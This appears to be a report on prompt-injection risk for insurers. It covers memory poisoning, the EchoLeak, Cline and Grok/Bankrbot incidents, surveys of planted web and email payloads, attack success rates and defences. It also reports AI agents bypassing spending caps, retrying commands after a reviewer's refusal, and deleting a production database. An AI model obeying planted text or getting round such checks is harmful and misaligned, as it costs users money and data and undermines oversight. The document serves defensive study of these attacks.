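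The experiment tested five memory systems with an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model. One tool output in the first session contained planted text, and the agent then carried on with ordinary tasks. Four of the systems stored some form of the text in about 98% of runs or more, and the fifth did so in 61%. Depending on the system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs. When the text was optimised for each memory system, the range rose to between 30% and 71%.

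The attack was weaker when the agent's memory was already full of harmless conversations, because the software was less likely to retrieve the planted text when it searched for relevant notes. In one system, the planted text then had no effect on later tasks. In another, the agent followed it in only about 5% of later tasks, but 45% of runs included at least one such task. A small chance per task therefore adds up over the many tasks an insurer covers in a year.

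Planted text can also multiply in memory. If the agent retrieves a false note, acts on it and saves a record of the action, the memory then holds another copy. Deleting the original may leave the copies. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving notes freely improves agents on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. According to *MemPoison* (2026), defences that screen notes as the agent saves them work much less well when the attack is subtler than direct corruption, such as a note that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

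However, a false note isn't proof of an attack. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learned by writing text files for themselves while practising tasks such as building towers. One agent wrote that it had to throw the blocks rather than place them. Nobody had planted this belief, and the agent built taller towers after researchers erased it. An adjuster who finds a wrong account number in an agent's memory would need to know whether a thief supplied it or the agent made a mistake.

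### An altered supplier record

Suppose someone changes the account number in Harlow Timber's record on 10 November. The wholesaler buys nothing from Harlow for the next eight weeks, so its agent never looks up the number. The wholesaler could test the agent every day in that period and see nothing wrong, unless a tester asked about Harlow.

The agent then makes five payments of $80,000 to the false account, on 5, 12, 19 and 26 January and 2 February. Harlow complains on 3 February. The total is $400,000, as in the earlier example, but this time the wholesaler's policy ended on 19 January and a new one began the next day. Both policies have the same terms as before, a retention of $25,000 and a sublimit of $100,000 for each loss.

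The insurer first has to decide which policy applies, and that depends on what counts as the date of the loss. The last column below assumes that all payments assigned to one policy count as a single loss.

| Date that counts | Loss under old policy | Loss under new policy | Insurers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration of the record, 10 November | $400,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Each payment | $240,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
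| Discovery, 3 February | $0 | $400,000 | $100,000 |

The alteration is the thief's wrongful act, but the wholesaler had not yet lost any money on 11 November, and correcting the record that day would have cost almost nothing. The alteration may also be impossible to date if the collection keeps no earlier versions of its documents. The payment dates are when the wholesaler lost money in the ordinary sense, and the bank can prove them. The discovery date is often easy to establish too, but using it can assign the whole loss to a policy that didn't exist when the trouble began.

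The choice between them depends on the policy wording. Some crime policies cover losses the policyholder discovers during the policy period, while others cover losses it sustains during that period. The type of policy that applies may also be in dispute. Leung and colleagues note that a poisoned retrieval source may look like either a cyber intrusion or a technology company's professional error, and policies for the two may use different dates. If the new policy had also added an exclusion for AI-related losses, the wholesaler would recover nothing under a discovery rule, but a rule based on the date of the alteration would leave its claim under the old policy intact.

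The parties could also disagree about how many losses occurred. An insurer could say there was one loss because one altered record caused all the payments. The wholesaler could reply that there were five, because the agent made five separate payments, looked up the account each time, and could have been stopped each time. If the wholesaler wins that argument, the insurers pay the same $275,000 as in the earlier five-loss example, and the choice of date no longer affects the total.

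The agent's memory could complicate this further. Suppose the agent saved the false account number in its notes after the first payment, and a routine update restored Harlow's correct record on 14 January. The agent would then have taken the account number for the last three payments from its notes, and anyone who checked the supplier files when Harlow complained in February would find the correct number. The wholesaler might call the notes a second cause and claim at least two losses, and the insurer would answer that both go back to the same alteration in November.

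## Which losses have actually occurred?

The wholesaler's $400,000 loss is hypothetical, and there are few real losses to compare with it in the public record up to early December 2026. Most incidents described as prompt injection are demonstrations in which researchers found a flaw and harmed nobody. Security companies have also found instructions planted on websites and in emails, usually without learning whether any agent followed them. A few attacks succeeded, but nobody estimated the damage. Losses with a dollar figure are the rarest, and the best documented is a theft of cryptocurrency worth about $200,000 at most.

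### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

EchoLeak, probably the best known of these flaws, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions from the company's email, files and chats. Aim Security discovered the flaw and published its findings in June 2025. An attacker could plant text in an ordinary email to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email together with confidential material. The planted text could then make Copilot put some of the material into a web address in its answer, and the employee's browser would contact that address automatically to load an image. Leung and colleagues list EchoLeak as a "zero-click" vulnerability, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything.

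The EchoLeak attack would have leaked data, and it didn't require Copilot to be able to make payments or delete anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, but it was also probably the party best able to check. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence of a flaw, but it provides no evidence that anyone suffered a loss. It should still interest insurers, because every company using the product was exposed at the same time and none of them could have fixed the flaw themselves.

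PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed the user's own rules and lifted spending caps. This is another reason to enforce caps outside the model.

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July, with targets ranging from Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to an agent's stored memory. An insurer can infer from this how hard researchers are looking for flaws, and perhaps how easy the flaws are to find. The four results don't belong in a table of losses, and neither does the two-cent transfer to bunq, which the bank dealt with before any customer lost money.

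### Planted text found in the wild

Several companies looked for planted text outside the laboratory in 2026. Google searched an archive of public web pages. Two reports catalogued live pages: *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani for the security company Forcepoint. Zscaler followed two campaigns on the web, and Mascellino reported Barracuda's findings on email.

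| Report | Date | Where the text was | Most harmful request | Evidence that an agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | March 2026 | Web pages | Pay $5,000; delete a database | No confirmed success for its main case |
| Google | April 2026 | Archived web pages | Delete the user's files; steal data | None reported |
| Sewani | April 2026 | Ten web pages | Pay $5,000; delete what looks like a backup folder | None shown |
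| Zscaler | July 2026 | Fake software documentation and a lookalike finance site | Pay $3, or a similar sum in cryptocurrency | Four of 26 models paid in a test without real money |
| Mascellino | October 2026 | Emails | Change a supplier's payment details | None reported |

Google ran the broadest of these searches, and its results were the least alarming. It used Common Crawl, an archive that publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched the pages for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and had people review the results. Most of the raw hits were articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI summaries add useful context. One page contained instructions for agents to open a second page that never finishes loading,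 which could waste a little computing time. Google found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It also found instructions to delete files, which it thought were unlikely to work.

Google's most quoted result is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive's snapshots also differ in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. The archive leaves out most social media and all private email. The figure is reasonable evidence of growing interest among attackers, but an insurer can't calculate a claim frequency from it.

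Unit 42 is more pessimistic and argues that attackers are now actively using the technique. It identified 22 ways of building and hiding planted text. However, it grades severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has limited visibility into which techniques work. A hidden instruction for agents to delete their databases counts as "critical" even if no agent ever reads it. The "high" grade includes pages designed to make an agent buy running shoes, take out a subscription or make a donation. An underwriter could easily mistake these grades for measures of the size of losses.

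The most elaborate page in Unit 42's collection, which it first reported in December 2025, advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount. It contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad-checker approve the ad. If the attack had worked, shoppers would have lost money, and the advertising platform might have faced their complaints. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checker in actual use.

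Sewani shows no victim and no completed payment, despite writing as though every payload ends with an agent acting on it. Several of the ten payloads look more like jokes or experiments. One asks for a poem about corn, and another asks for the word "cows" to be repeated throughout a summary. Sewani treats the exact amount and detailed steps in the $5,000 request as a sign that somebody meant it for immediate use. That may be right, but somebody could also have written the same request as a joke.

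An insurer that simply added these collections together would count some attackers twice. Unit 42 and Sewani both list the site with the $5,000 request, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the one selling running shoes.

### Did anyone's agent pay?

The first campaign Zscaler described comes closest to a theft by planted text on a web page. Someone built fake documentation for a software library and pushed it up the search results. An agent looking for help with a programming error would find hidden text presenting a $3 licence key as the solution. The page let both agents and human visitors pay by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, so even a completed payment wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

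The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the wallet in earlier attacks. To see whether the trick could work, Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tried it with 26 models. Four of them paid, though the money wasn't real. Zscaler documents no payment by a victim's agent.

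The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the same two campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated, and Zscaler's own account doesn't support it. Such entries are worth checking against the original report before they are included in a loss table.

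In the second campaign, attackers planted text to make AI systems treat a lookalike site as the official site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Without that comparison, two models accepted it, under different conditions. The risk is that a person trusts the AI's recommendation and enters their details on the fake site. That person would probably report the incident as ordinary phishing.

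The emails that Barracuda analysed also need a person to complete the attack. The main sample resembled internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader. Its hidden text could make an assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent, so the assistant needed no ability except summarising. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails.

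Another of Barracuda's examples closely resembles the wholesaler's case. Hidden text in an invoice email instructed the AI summarising it to add a fake priority task to change a vendor's payment details. An employee who followed the summary would send the next payment to the attacker. Mascellino reports no such payment and no victim. If it happened, the bank's records would show an employee making an authorised transfer, and the company might never check the summary.

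Injected instructions don't always come from criminals. On 4 December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese computing provider, had been sending instructions to its customers' agents. When a developer's agent made ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool, some returned errors containing requests for the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code and the agent's operating instructions.

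The developer supplied none of this, and The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had done so. The developer's tests pointed to Alibaba's own servers, though another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba then acknowledged the responses, calling them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop sending them as prompts. The case involved no loss, but it is awkward for anyone drafting a policy because the text came from a supplier the customer had chosen to trust, through a genuine connection, for what the supplier considered a security purpose.

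### How a bug report led to a bad Cline release

Cline is an AI coding tool that developers install on their own computers. In December 2025, its makers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and that the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. The agent had few permissions for Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that built new releases. An attacker who tampered with that storage could reach the credentials for publishing releases.

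Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. Khan followed up three times, got no answer and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong credential for npm, the service that distributes Cline's command-line version. On 17 February, someone used the still-valid credential to publish a release that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on each user's machine. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since one person or an automated system can download the same release several times.

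The planted text turned up later in the title of a bug report. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted report from a public archive and dated it to the evening of 27 January, US Eastern time, almost two weeks before Khan's findings became public. The attacker had apparently copied the method from a test project that Khan had left visible. About five minutes after filing the report, the attacker closed it and changed its title to "user error".

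We can only infer that this text caused the bad release. Cline confirms the weakness and the stolen credential, but describes what an attacker could have done with planted text and doesn't publish a record of the agent doing it. Bargury offers the recovered bug report as the missing evidence, but couldn't recover the scripts used in the attack, which the attacker had also deleted. The inference is still strong, because the planted title fits a route that Khan had already described to Cline in detail.

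Cline calls the impact low. OpenClaw is legitimate software, Cline's own program was unchanged from the previous release, and Cline says that nobody accessed user data. Bargury objects that the severity "is as high as it gets", because the attacker could have used the same access to deliver something far worse. An insurer needs both judgments, since Cline's is closer to what a claim would have paid and Bargury's is closer to the risk an insurer would have to price. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug bounty hunter, someone who finds security flaws for rewards, and meant the release as a demonstration, in which case the limited harm was a matter of luck.

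Nobody has published a figure for the loss, but Cline and its users both had to spend time responding. Cline checked its releases since December across four distribution channels and started working with outside security firms. Its users had to find out whether they had the bad version and remove a program they hadn't asked for. If each of the 4,000 downloads took somebody one hour to deal with, at $50 an hour, the total would be $200,000, but no single user would have lost enough to make an insurance claim or even mention the loss publicly.

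The planted text was also only one of several causes. Cline didn't act on Khan's report for 39 days, then deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active. If it had deleted the right one on 9 February, the bad release of 17 February probably wouldn't have appeared, even though the attacker had planted the text three weeks earlier. An underwriter might learn more about this company from how it handles vulnerability reports than from which model it uses.

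### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

In May 2026, an attacker used two AI systems to take three billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB. The systems were Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, which carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in posts. Bankrbot's operator, Bankr, had automatically created a wallet for Grok's X account. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that only Grok's account controlled it.

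The attacker first sent the wallet a digital token that works as a Bankr membership pass. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* concluded that the pass had widened the wallet's power to make transfers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it and relay it to Bankrbot. Grok did so, and Bankrbot treated the translation as an order from the wallet's owner. It sent the DRB to the attacker, who sold it almost immediately.

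Both systems behaved more or less normally. Grok translated some Morse code, and Bankrbot carried out an instruction from an account that was authorized to give it. The attacker was a user of Grok but had no right to use the wallet, so the case is arguably direct prompt injection for Grok and indirect for Bankrbot. An insurer that covered only one of the two types would struggle to decide whether its policy applied.

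The evidence for the payment is very good. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* identifies the transaction in the public ledger, where anyone can check it, and reports that Grok's account confirmed the attack on X. The evidence for the planted text is weaker. The attacker's post disappeared and CryptoSlate couldn't examine it, so accounts of exactly how the Morse code worked rely on what other people saw or reconstructed.

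The dollar value of the loss is less certain than the fact that the payment happened. BeInCrypto puts it at roughly $150,000, Live Bitcoin News at $174,000 at the time of the transfer, and the AI Incident Database at about $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), another machine-written entry, gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. The quantity of DRB is the same in each case, so the difference comes from the price used. A policy that covers cryptocurrency therefore has to specify which price source applies and at what time.

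Bankr said that the attacker had returned about 80% of the money and that the rest was in dispute. AMBCrypto gives a range of 80% to 88%, but adds that official statements hadn't fully verified it. According to TodayOnChain, a group called the DRB Task Force says the attacker offered a refund only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details. If that's true, victims will probably recover nothing from attackers who stay anonymous.

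These uncertainties make a large difference to the final loss:

| Value of the DRB | Loss if 80% came back | Loss if 88% came back |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| $174,000 | $34,800 | $20,880 |
| $200,000 | $40,000 | $24,000 |

If a policy with the wholesaler's $25,000 retention covered the theft and deducted the refund from the loss, the insurer would pay between nothing and $15,000, even though headlines gave figures of $150,000 and more. An adjuster would also have to establish whose money it was. Grok can't legally own a wallet, xAI reportedly didn't administer this one, and the refund went to Bankr.

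Bankr afterwards disabled actions triggered by replies on X and offered customers tighter controls over who can give its software instructions. Those changes address the connection between the two systems, which allowed the attack to cause damage that better Morse code translation wouldn't have prevented.

### Small losses or hidden ones?

The simplest reading of this record is that planted text has so far cost very little, though it may also be too early for many claims to have appeared. In May, Addison (2026), writing for the security company Darktrace, still described prompt injection by email as a new category of risk that is emerging as organisations adopt AI assistants.

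*Coverage Without Casualties?*, a June 2026 study, compared 3,054 AI incidents with the insurance on offer. That total doesn't measure injection losses, because an AI incident need not involve planted text or any attacker. In April 2026, for example, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, without an attacker's involvement. Planted text could have caused the same loss, so the cause can't be determined from the damage alone.

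People who think the real losses are much larger usually argue that firms rarely disclose them or rarely recognise them. A firm that knows what happened may settle privately, and Trout and colleagues note that many AI cases end that way, while lawsuits can take months or years to resolve. Insurers can partly make up for this lack of disclosure with their own claims files. But a firm that never realised an agent had read planted text will report some other cause to its insurer, so the claims file will also be wrong.

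Ordinary fraud can look much like prompt injection to a company that discovers an altered supplier record and a missing payment. In November 2026, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, warned of attackers who altered business records or approval arrangements and then let the normal payment process send the money. The attackers used AI, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), but nothing in the report suggests that they planted text for a victim's agent to read, so it would be wrong to count these cases as injection losses. CERT-In didn't disclose how much money went missing.

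The public record probably overrepresents attacks on cryptocurrency and open software and underrepresents attacks on accounts departments, because attacks made in public are easier for outsiders to find. The Cline attacker planted text on a public site and the Grok attacker on a public social network. Both removed it, but a public archive had kept the Cline bug report and a public ledger had recorded the Grok transfer. The wholesaler's mailbox has no outside archive, so if an attacker's email tricked its agent and someone later deleted the message, outsiders would find no trace of it.

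Small thefts are especially likely to be missing from insurance claims. At $3 each, Zscaler's attacker would need 8,334 successful payments from one company to exceed a $25,000 retention. Somebody would presumably notice long before that, but a few such payments could pass as ordinary software purchases. The attacker could therefore profit from thousands of companies without causing an insurance claim.

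Victims' silence can't fully explain why so few losses are known. Google counted planted text on public web pages, which didn't depend on victims coming forward, and still found mostly pranks and crude experiments. If attackers were regularly making large sums from these pages, the pages should have looked more professional. This argument doesn't apply to targeted emails, which Google's archive doesn't contain. Large losses are also hard to hide for long. A supplier who hasn't received $400,000 will complain, and a company that loses that much will usually investigate, even if it doesn't tell the public.

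The view that losses are still small is fairly convincing for large thefts through public websites. It is much weaker for data leaks and for modest payments that an employee approved based on an AI assistant's summary. An insurer could start to measure those payments by asking, in every invoice-fraud claim, whether an AI system had read the invoice before a person did.

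## How often do attacks succeed against current agents?

Few losses are on record, so most evidence about how often attacks succeed comes from tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the year's strongest models, attacks on that model succeeded about 0.2% of the time in one set of tests and 8.5% of the time in another. Both figures can be right because the tests counted different things.

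### How a test works

A test needs a task, a planted instruction, a number of attempts, and a check on what the agent did. For the wholesaler's agent, the task might be to process ten invoices, one of which contains an instruction to pay a different account. The tester would then check whether the agent called the payment tool with that account number. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it did. Developers often publish the reverse as a "robustness" score, so 99% robustness means a 1% attack success rate.

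How a test defines a successful attack can change the measured success rate a good deal. In one public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that organizes contests in attacking AI systems, an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. If an agent paid a thief and then listed the payment in its summary, the attack counted as a failure. The wholesaler would still have lost the money unless somebody read the summary and called the bank in time. The resulting rate is therefore too low for an insurer's purposes, although the rule picks out the attacks likely to go on longest.

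Testers also have to decide whether the attacker can revise attacks that fail. A fixed test set, which is a list of attacks written in advance, is easy to repeat and gives every model the same attacks, but it becomes less useful as developers train their models against similar ones. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. An adaptive attacker, which can be a person or a program, revises the attack based on the agent's response. Andy Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that fixed tests create a false sense of security because real attackers aren't limited to a list.

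Adaptive tests can err in the other direction by giving the attacker too much information. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one automated attacker with access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and another with access only to the model's text. A thief who emails an invoice to the wholesaler usually sees neither and learns only whether money arrives. But the thief could practise on a home-made agent that uses the same model.

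### One attempt or many

Zou describes a contest involving 50 agents from ten leading AI developers. Zou reports an attack success rate of 100% and one violation of the agents' rules for every 25 chats, or 4%. The 100% is presumably the share of targets that somebody eventually broke, while the 4% is a rate per chat. An insurer that used 100% as the rate per chat would overestimate it by a factor of 25.

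A simple formula connects the two kinds of rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

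| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 15 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 14.0% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 79.4% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some targets are harder than others. Suppose an attacker has no chance against half of a group of agents and a 2% chance per attempt against the rest. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on each agent would break about 43% of them, compared with 63% if every agent had a 1% chance of being broken on each independent attempt.

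VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt and practically 100% long before the 200th. Most likely, attacks succeeded quickly in some test situations and almost never in others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so an insurer could infer very little about an agent's risk from the model's name alone.

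The formula may instead understate the risk if an attacker finds out why an attempt failed, because the next one could have a better chance. Defenders can learn too. After three strange invoices from one address, the wholesaler could block the address and prevent a fourth attempt.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded in the outside evaluation of Anthropic's coding agent, but a true success rate of up to about 0.4% per attempt is still statistically plausible. By the same formula, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at a 0.4% success rate would succeed at least once about a third of the time. If the 720 attempts covered only a few situations, the true rate could plausibly be even higher.

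### Results for recent models

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red planted instructions in third-party material, and OpenAI counted failures per query. Another test used 1,810 attacks supplied by Gray Swan and selected from its 2026 contests. These attacks covered coding, tool use and operating a computer, and their aims included data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. OpenAI estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. It also tested agents on a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this set-up to provoke bad behaviour.

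| Test | What the percentage counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Queries in which the attack succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's selected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Simulated message board | Runs in which the agent followed the instructions | 52% | 0% |

Each row allows a fair comparison of the two models, and Astra did much better in all three. Failure rates in different rows are not comparable because they come from different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed 4% of the time on one test and 52% on another.

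The GPT-Red result may somewhat overstate Astra's resistance to attack, because OpenAI used the same approach to train the model as to test it. The Gray Swan attacks are better evidence because they come from outside the company, but people wrote them before Astra was released. Attackers who could study Astra itself might do better. Converting the 8.5% into a rate per attempt would also be a mistake. The formula gives about 0.6%, but the true average for a single attempt is higher if some situations are much easier to attack than others.

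Headlines tend to quote the success rate for direct attacks, which is usually far lower than the rate for indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate at about 0.05% for direct attacks and notes that more attacks succeeded when they arrived through tools. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's family, scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The wholesaler's risk depends on the indirect score. If OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol the same test as Astra, GPT-6 Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra. A company that writes only "GPT-6" on an insurance application therefore omits which model it uses, and that is important for assessing the risk.

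Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Digital Applied (2026), a company that analysed the card, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 in coding tasks, against 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attackers were adaptive and had 200 attempts at each scenario. An underwriter would need to know whether 0.41% is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If it is a share of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once in a scenario about 56% of the time.

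A newer model isn't always safer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but that it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, in tests of coding and computer use. A policyholder whose software vendor upgrades automatically could also go through several models during an annual policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 75 days after Astra's. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with version 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a system card that again has its own section on prompt injection.

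System cards may also report robustness to attacks that have little to do with planted text. The "adversarial robustness" chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreaks aimed at getting help with cyberattacks or with causing chemical and biological harm. A model could refuse all such requests and still follow instructions planted in a stranger's invoice.

Public contests provide evidence from people who don't work for the developer. In Gray Swan's contest on indirect injection, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks. The agents included email assistants, shopping bots, coding agents and agents that operated a computer, in 41 scenarios. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.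 The 8.5% is a rate per attempt, so it isn't comparable to Astra's 8.5%. The prizes totaled $40,000, a tenth of what the wholesaler's thief takes, so a criminal with a good target might try harder than the contestants.

None of these results separates the effect of the model from the effects of the system around it. If one company's agent fails less often than another's, the reason could be the model, a filter, or the wording of the developer's instructions. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to present an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time. An insurer could use a similar method to test whether a particular control justifies a discount.

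### What defences achieve and what they cost

Adaptive testing has broken many defences that looked strong against a fixed list of attacks. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against the defences of Gemini 2.0, which was current in early 2025, in 16 of 24 cases. The Hacker News (2025) reports Google's conclusion that such attacks can make basic protections ineffective. A vendor's quoted success rate for its defence means little unless the attackers knew about the defence and had time to work around it.

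**Training the model to resist attacks** probably inconveniences users the least. Google DeepMind (2025) generated attacks automatically, placed them in realistic tasks, and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's request. It found no significant effect on the model's normal performance, but added that no model is immune. OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that this kind of training has improved a lot since then. However, it is aimed at planted instructions rather than planted facts.

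**Filters** vary more in how much the user loses. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* describes several defences working together, some of which The Hacker News lists. For example, Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers and doesn't display images from outside addresses, which closes the route EchoLeak used. Ordinary software can do this no matter how persuasive the planted text is, and the user loses only some pictures and links.

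Filters that try to recognise malicious text are more troublesome. If the wholesaler received 2,000 invoices a month and a filter flagged a fifth of the harmless ones, as the general-purpose detectors mentioned earlier did, employees would have to check about 400 by hand. Cutting false alarms to 1% would leave only about 20 to check, but at that rate the detectors missed almost every planted instruction. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer screen, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so an attacker who could try that many times would still succeed more often than not.

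**Separating planning from untrusted data** means dividing the agent's work between two models. One sees the employee's request but never the invoices, and writes a fixed plan to read the amount and account number, compare them with the supplier's record, and schedule the payment. The other reads the invoice but has no tools, and can only supply the values the plan needs. Text in the invoice then can't add a step to the plan. This makes the agent less flexible. If a supplier writes that half the timber is delayed and a credit note will follow, the plan has no step for that, and a person has to take over. The invoice can also supply a false account number, which the comparison will catch only if the supplier's record is correct.

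Narrow permissions, such as letting the agent draft payments but not release them, limit the damage without changing the attack success rate. The wholesaler's staff then have to spend time releasing each payment. A monthly ceiling per supplier takes less work, but it might hold up a large, genuine timber order in a busy spring.

**Human confirmation** has the most detailed published measurements, although they come from a different kind of test. OpenAI tested agents in realistic email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

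| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented most of the older model's unauthorised transactions. It helped less with Astra, perhaps because the remaining mistakes were in cases the model did not identify as needing approval, and the policy made no real difference to data leaks. It also works only if the model follows it. OpenAI tested what happens after a separate reviewing model blocks a command in its coding agent. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while Astra never did. Like spending caps, approval steps are therefore safer when ordinary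 software enforces them.

Users can turn off confirmation prompts, which are tedious. Constantin describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that its discoverers rated "high" by default and "critical" once a user had switched on "Act without asking". Users who are asked for confirmation often agree too readily, as most of the paid developers in Anthropic's study did. An underwriter should ask whether the product has an approval step and whether the policyholder has changed the default setting.

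### Why a test rate is not a claim frequency

Testers plant text in every trial, so a test can't show how often an agent meets planted text in ordinary use. It also can't show what a success would cost a particular company. To estimate a year's losses, an insurer needs both numbers as well as the success rate:

expected annual loss = planted texts read per year × success rate × average cost of a success

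Suppose a wholesaler and a market-research firm run the same agent, and planted text succeeds against it 1% of the time. All figures here are invented. The wholesaler's agent reads two well-made fake invoices a year, and each success costs $80,000, so the wholesaler can expect 0.02 successes and a loss of $1,600 a year. The research firm's agent reads public web pages and meets 1,000 planted texts a year, each of which costs $3 if it succeeds, so the firm can expect ten successes and a loss of $30. The research firm can expect 500 times as many successful attacks, but its expected loss is less than 2% of the wholesaler's, and it would never have a reason to make a claim.

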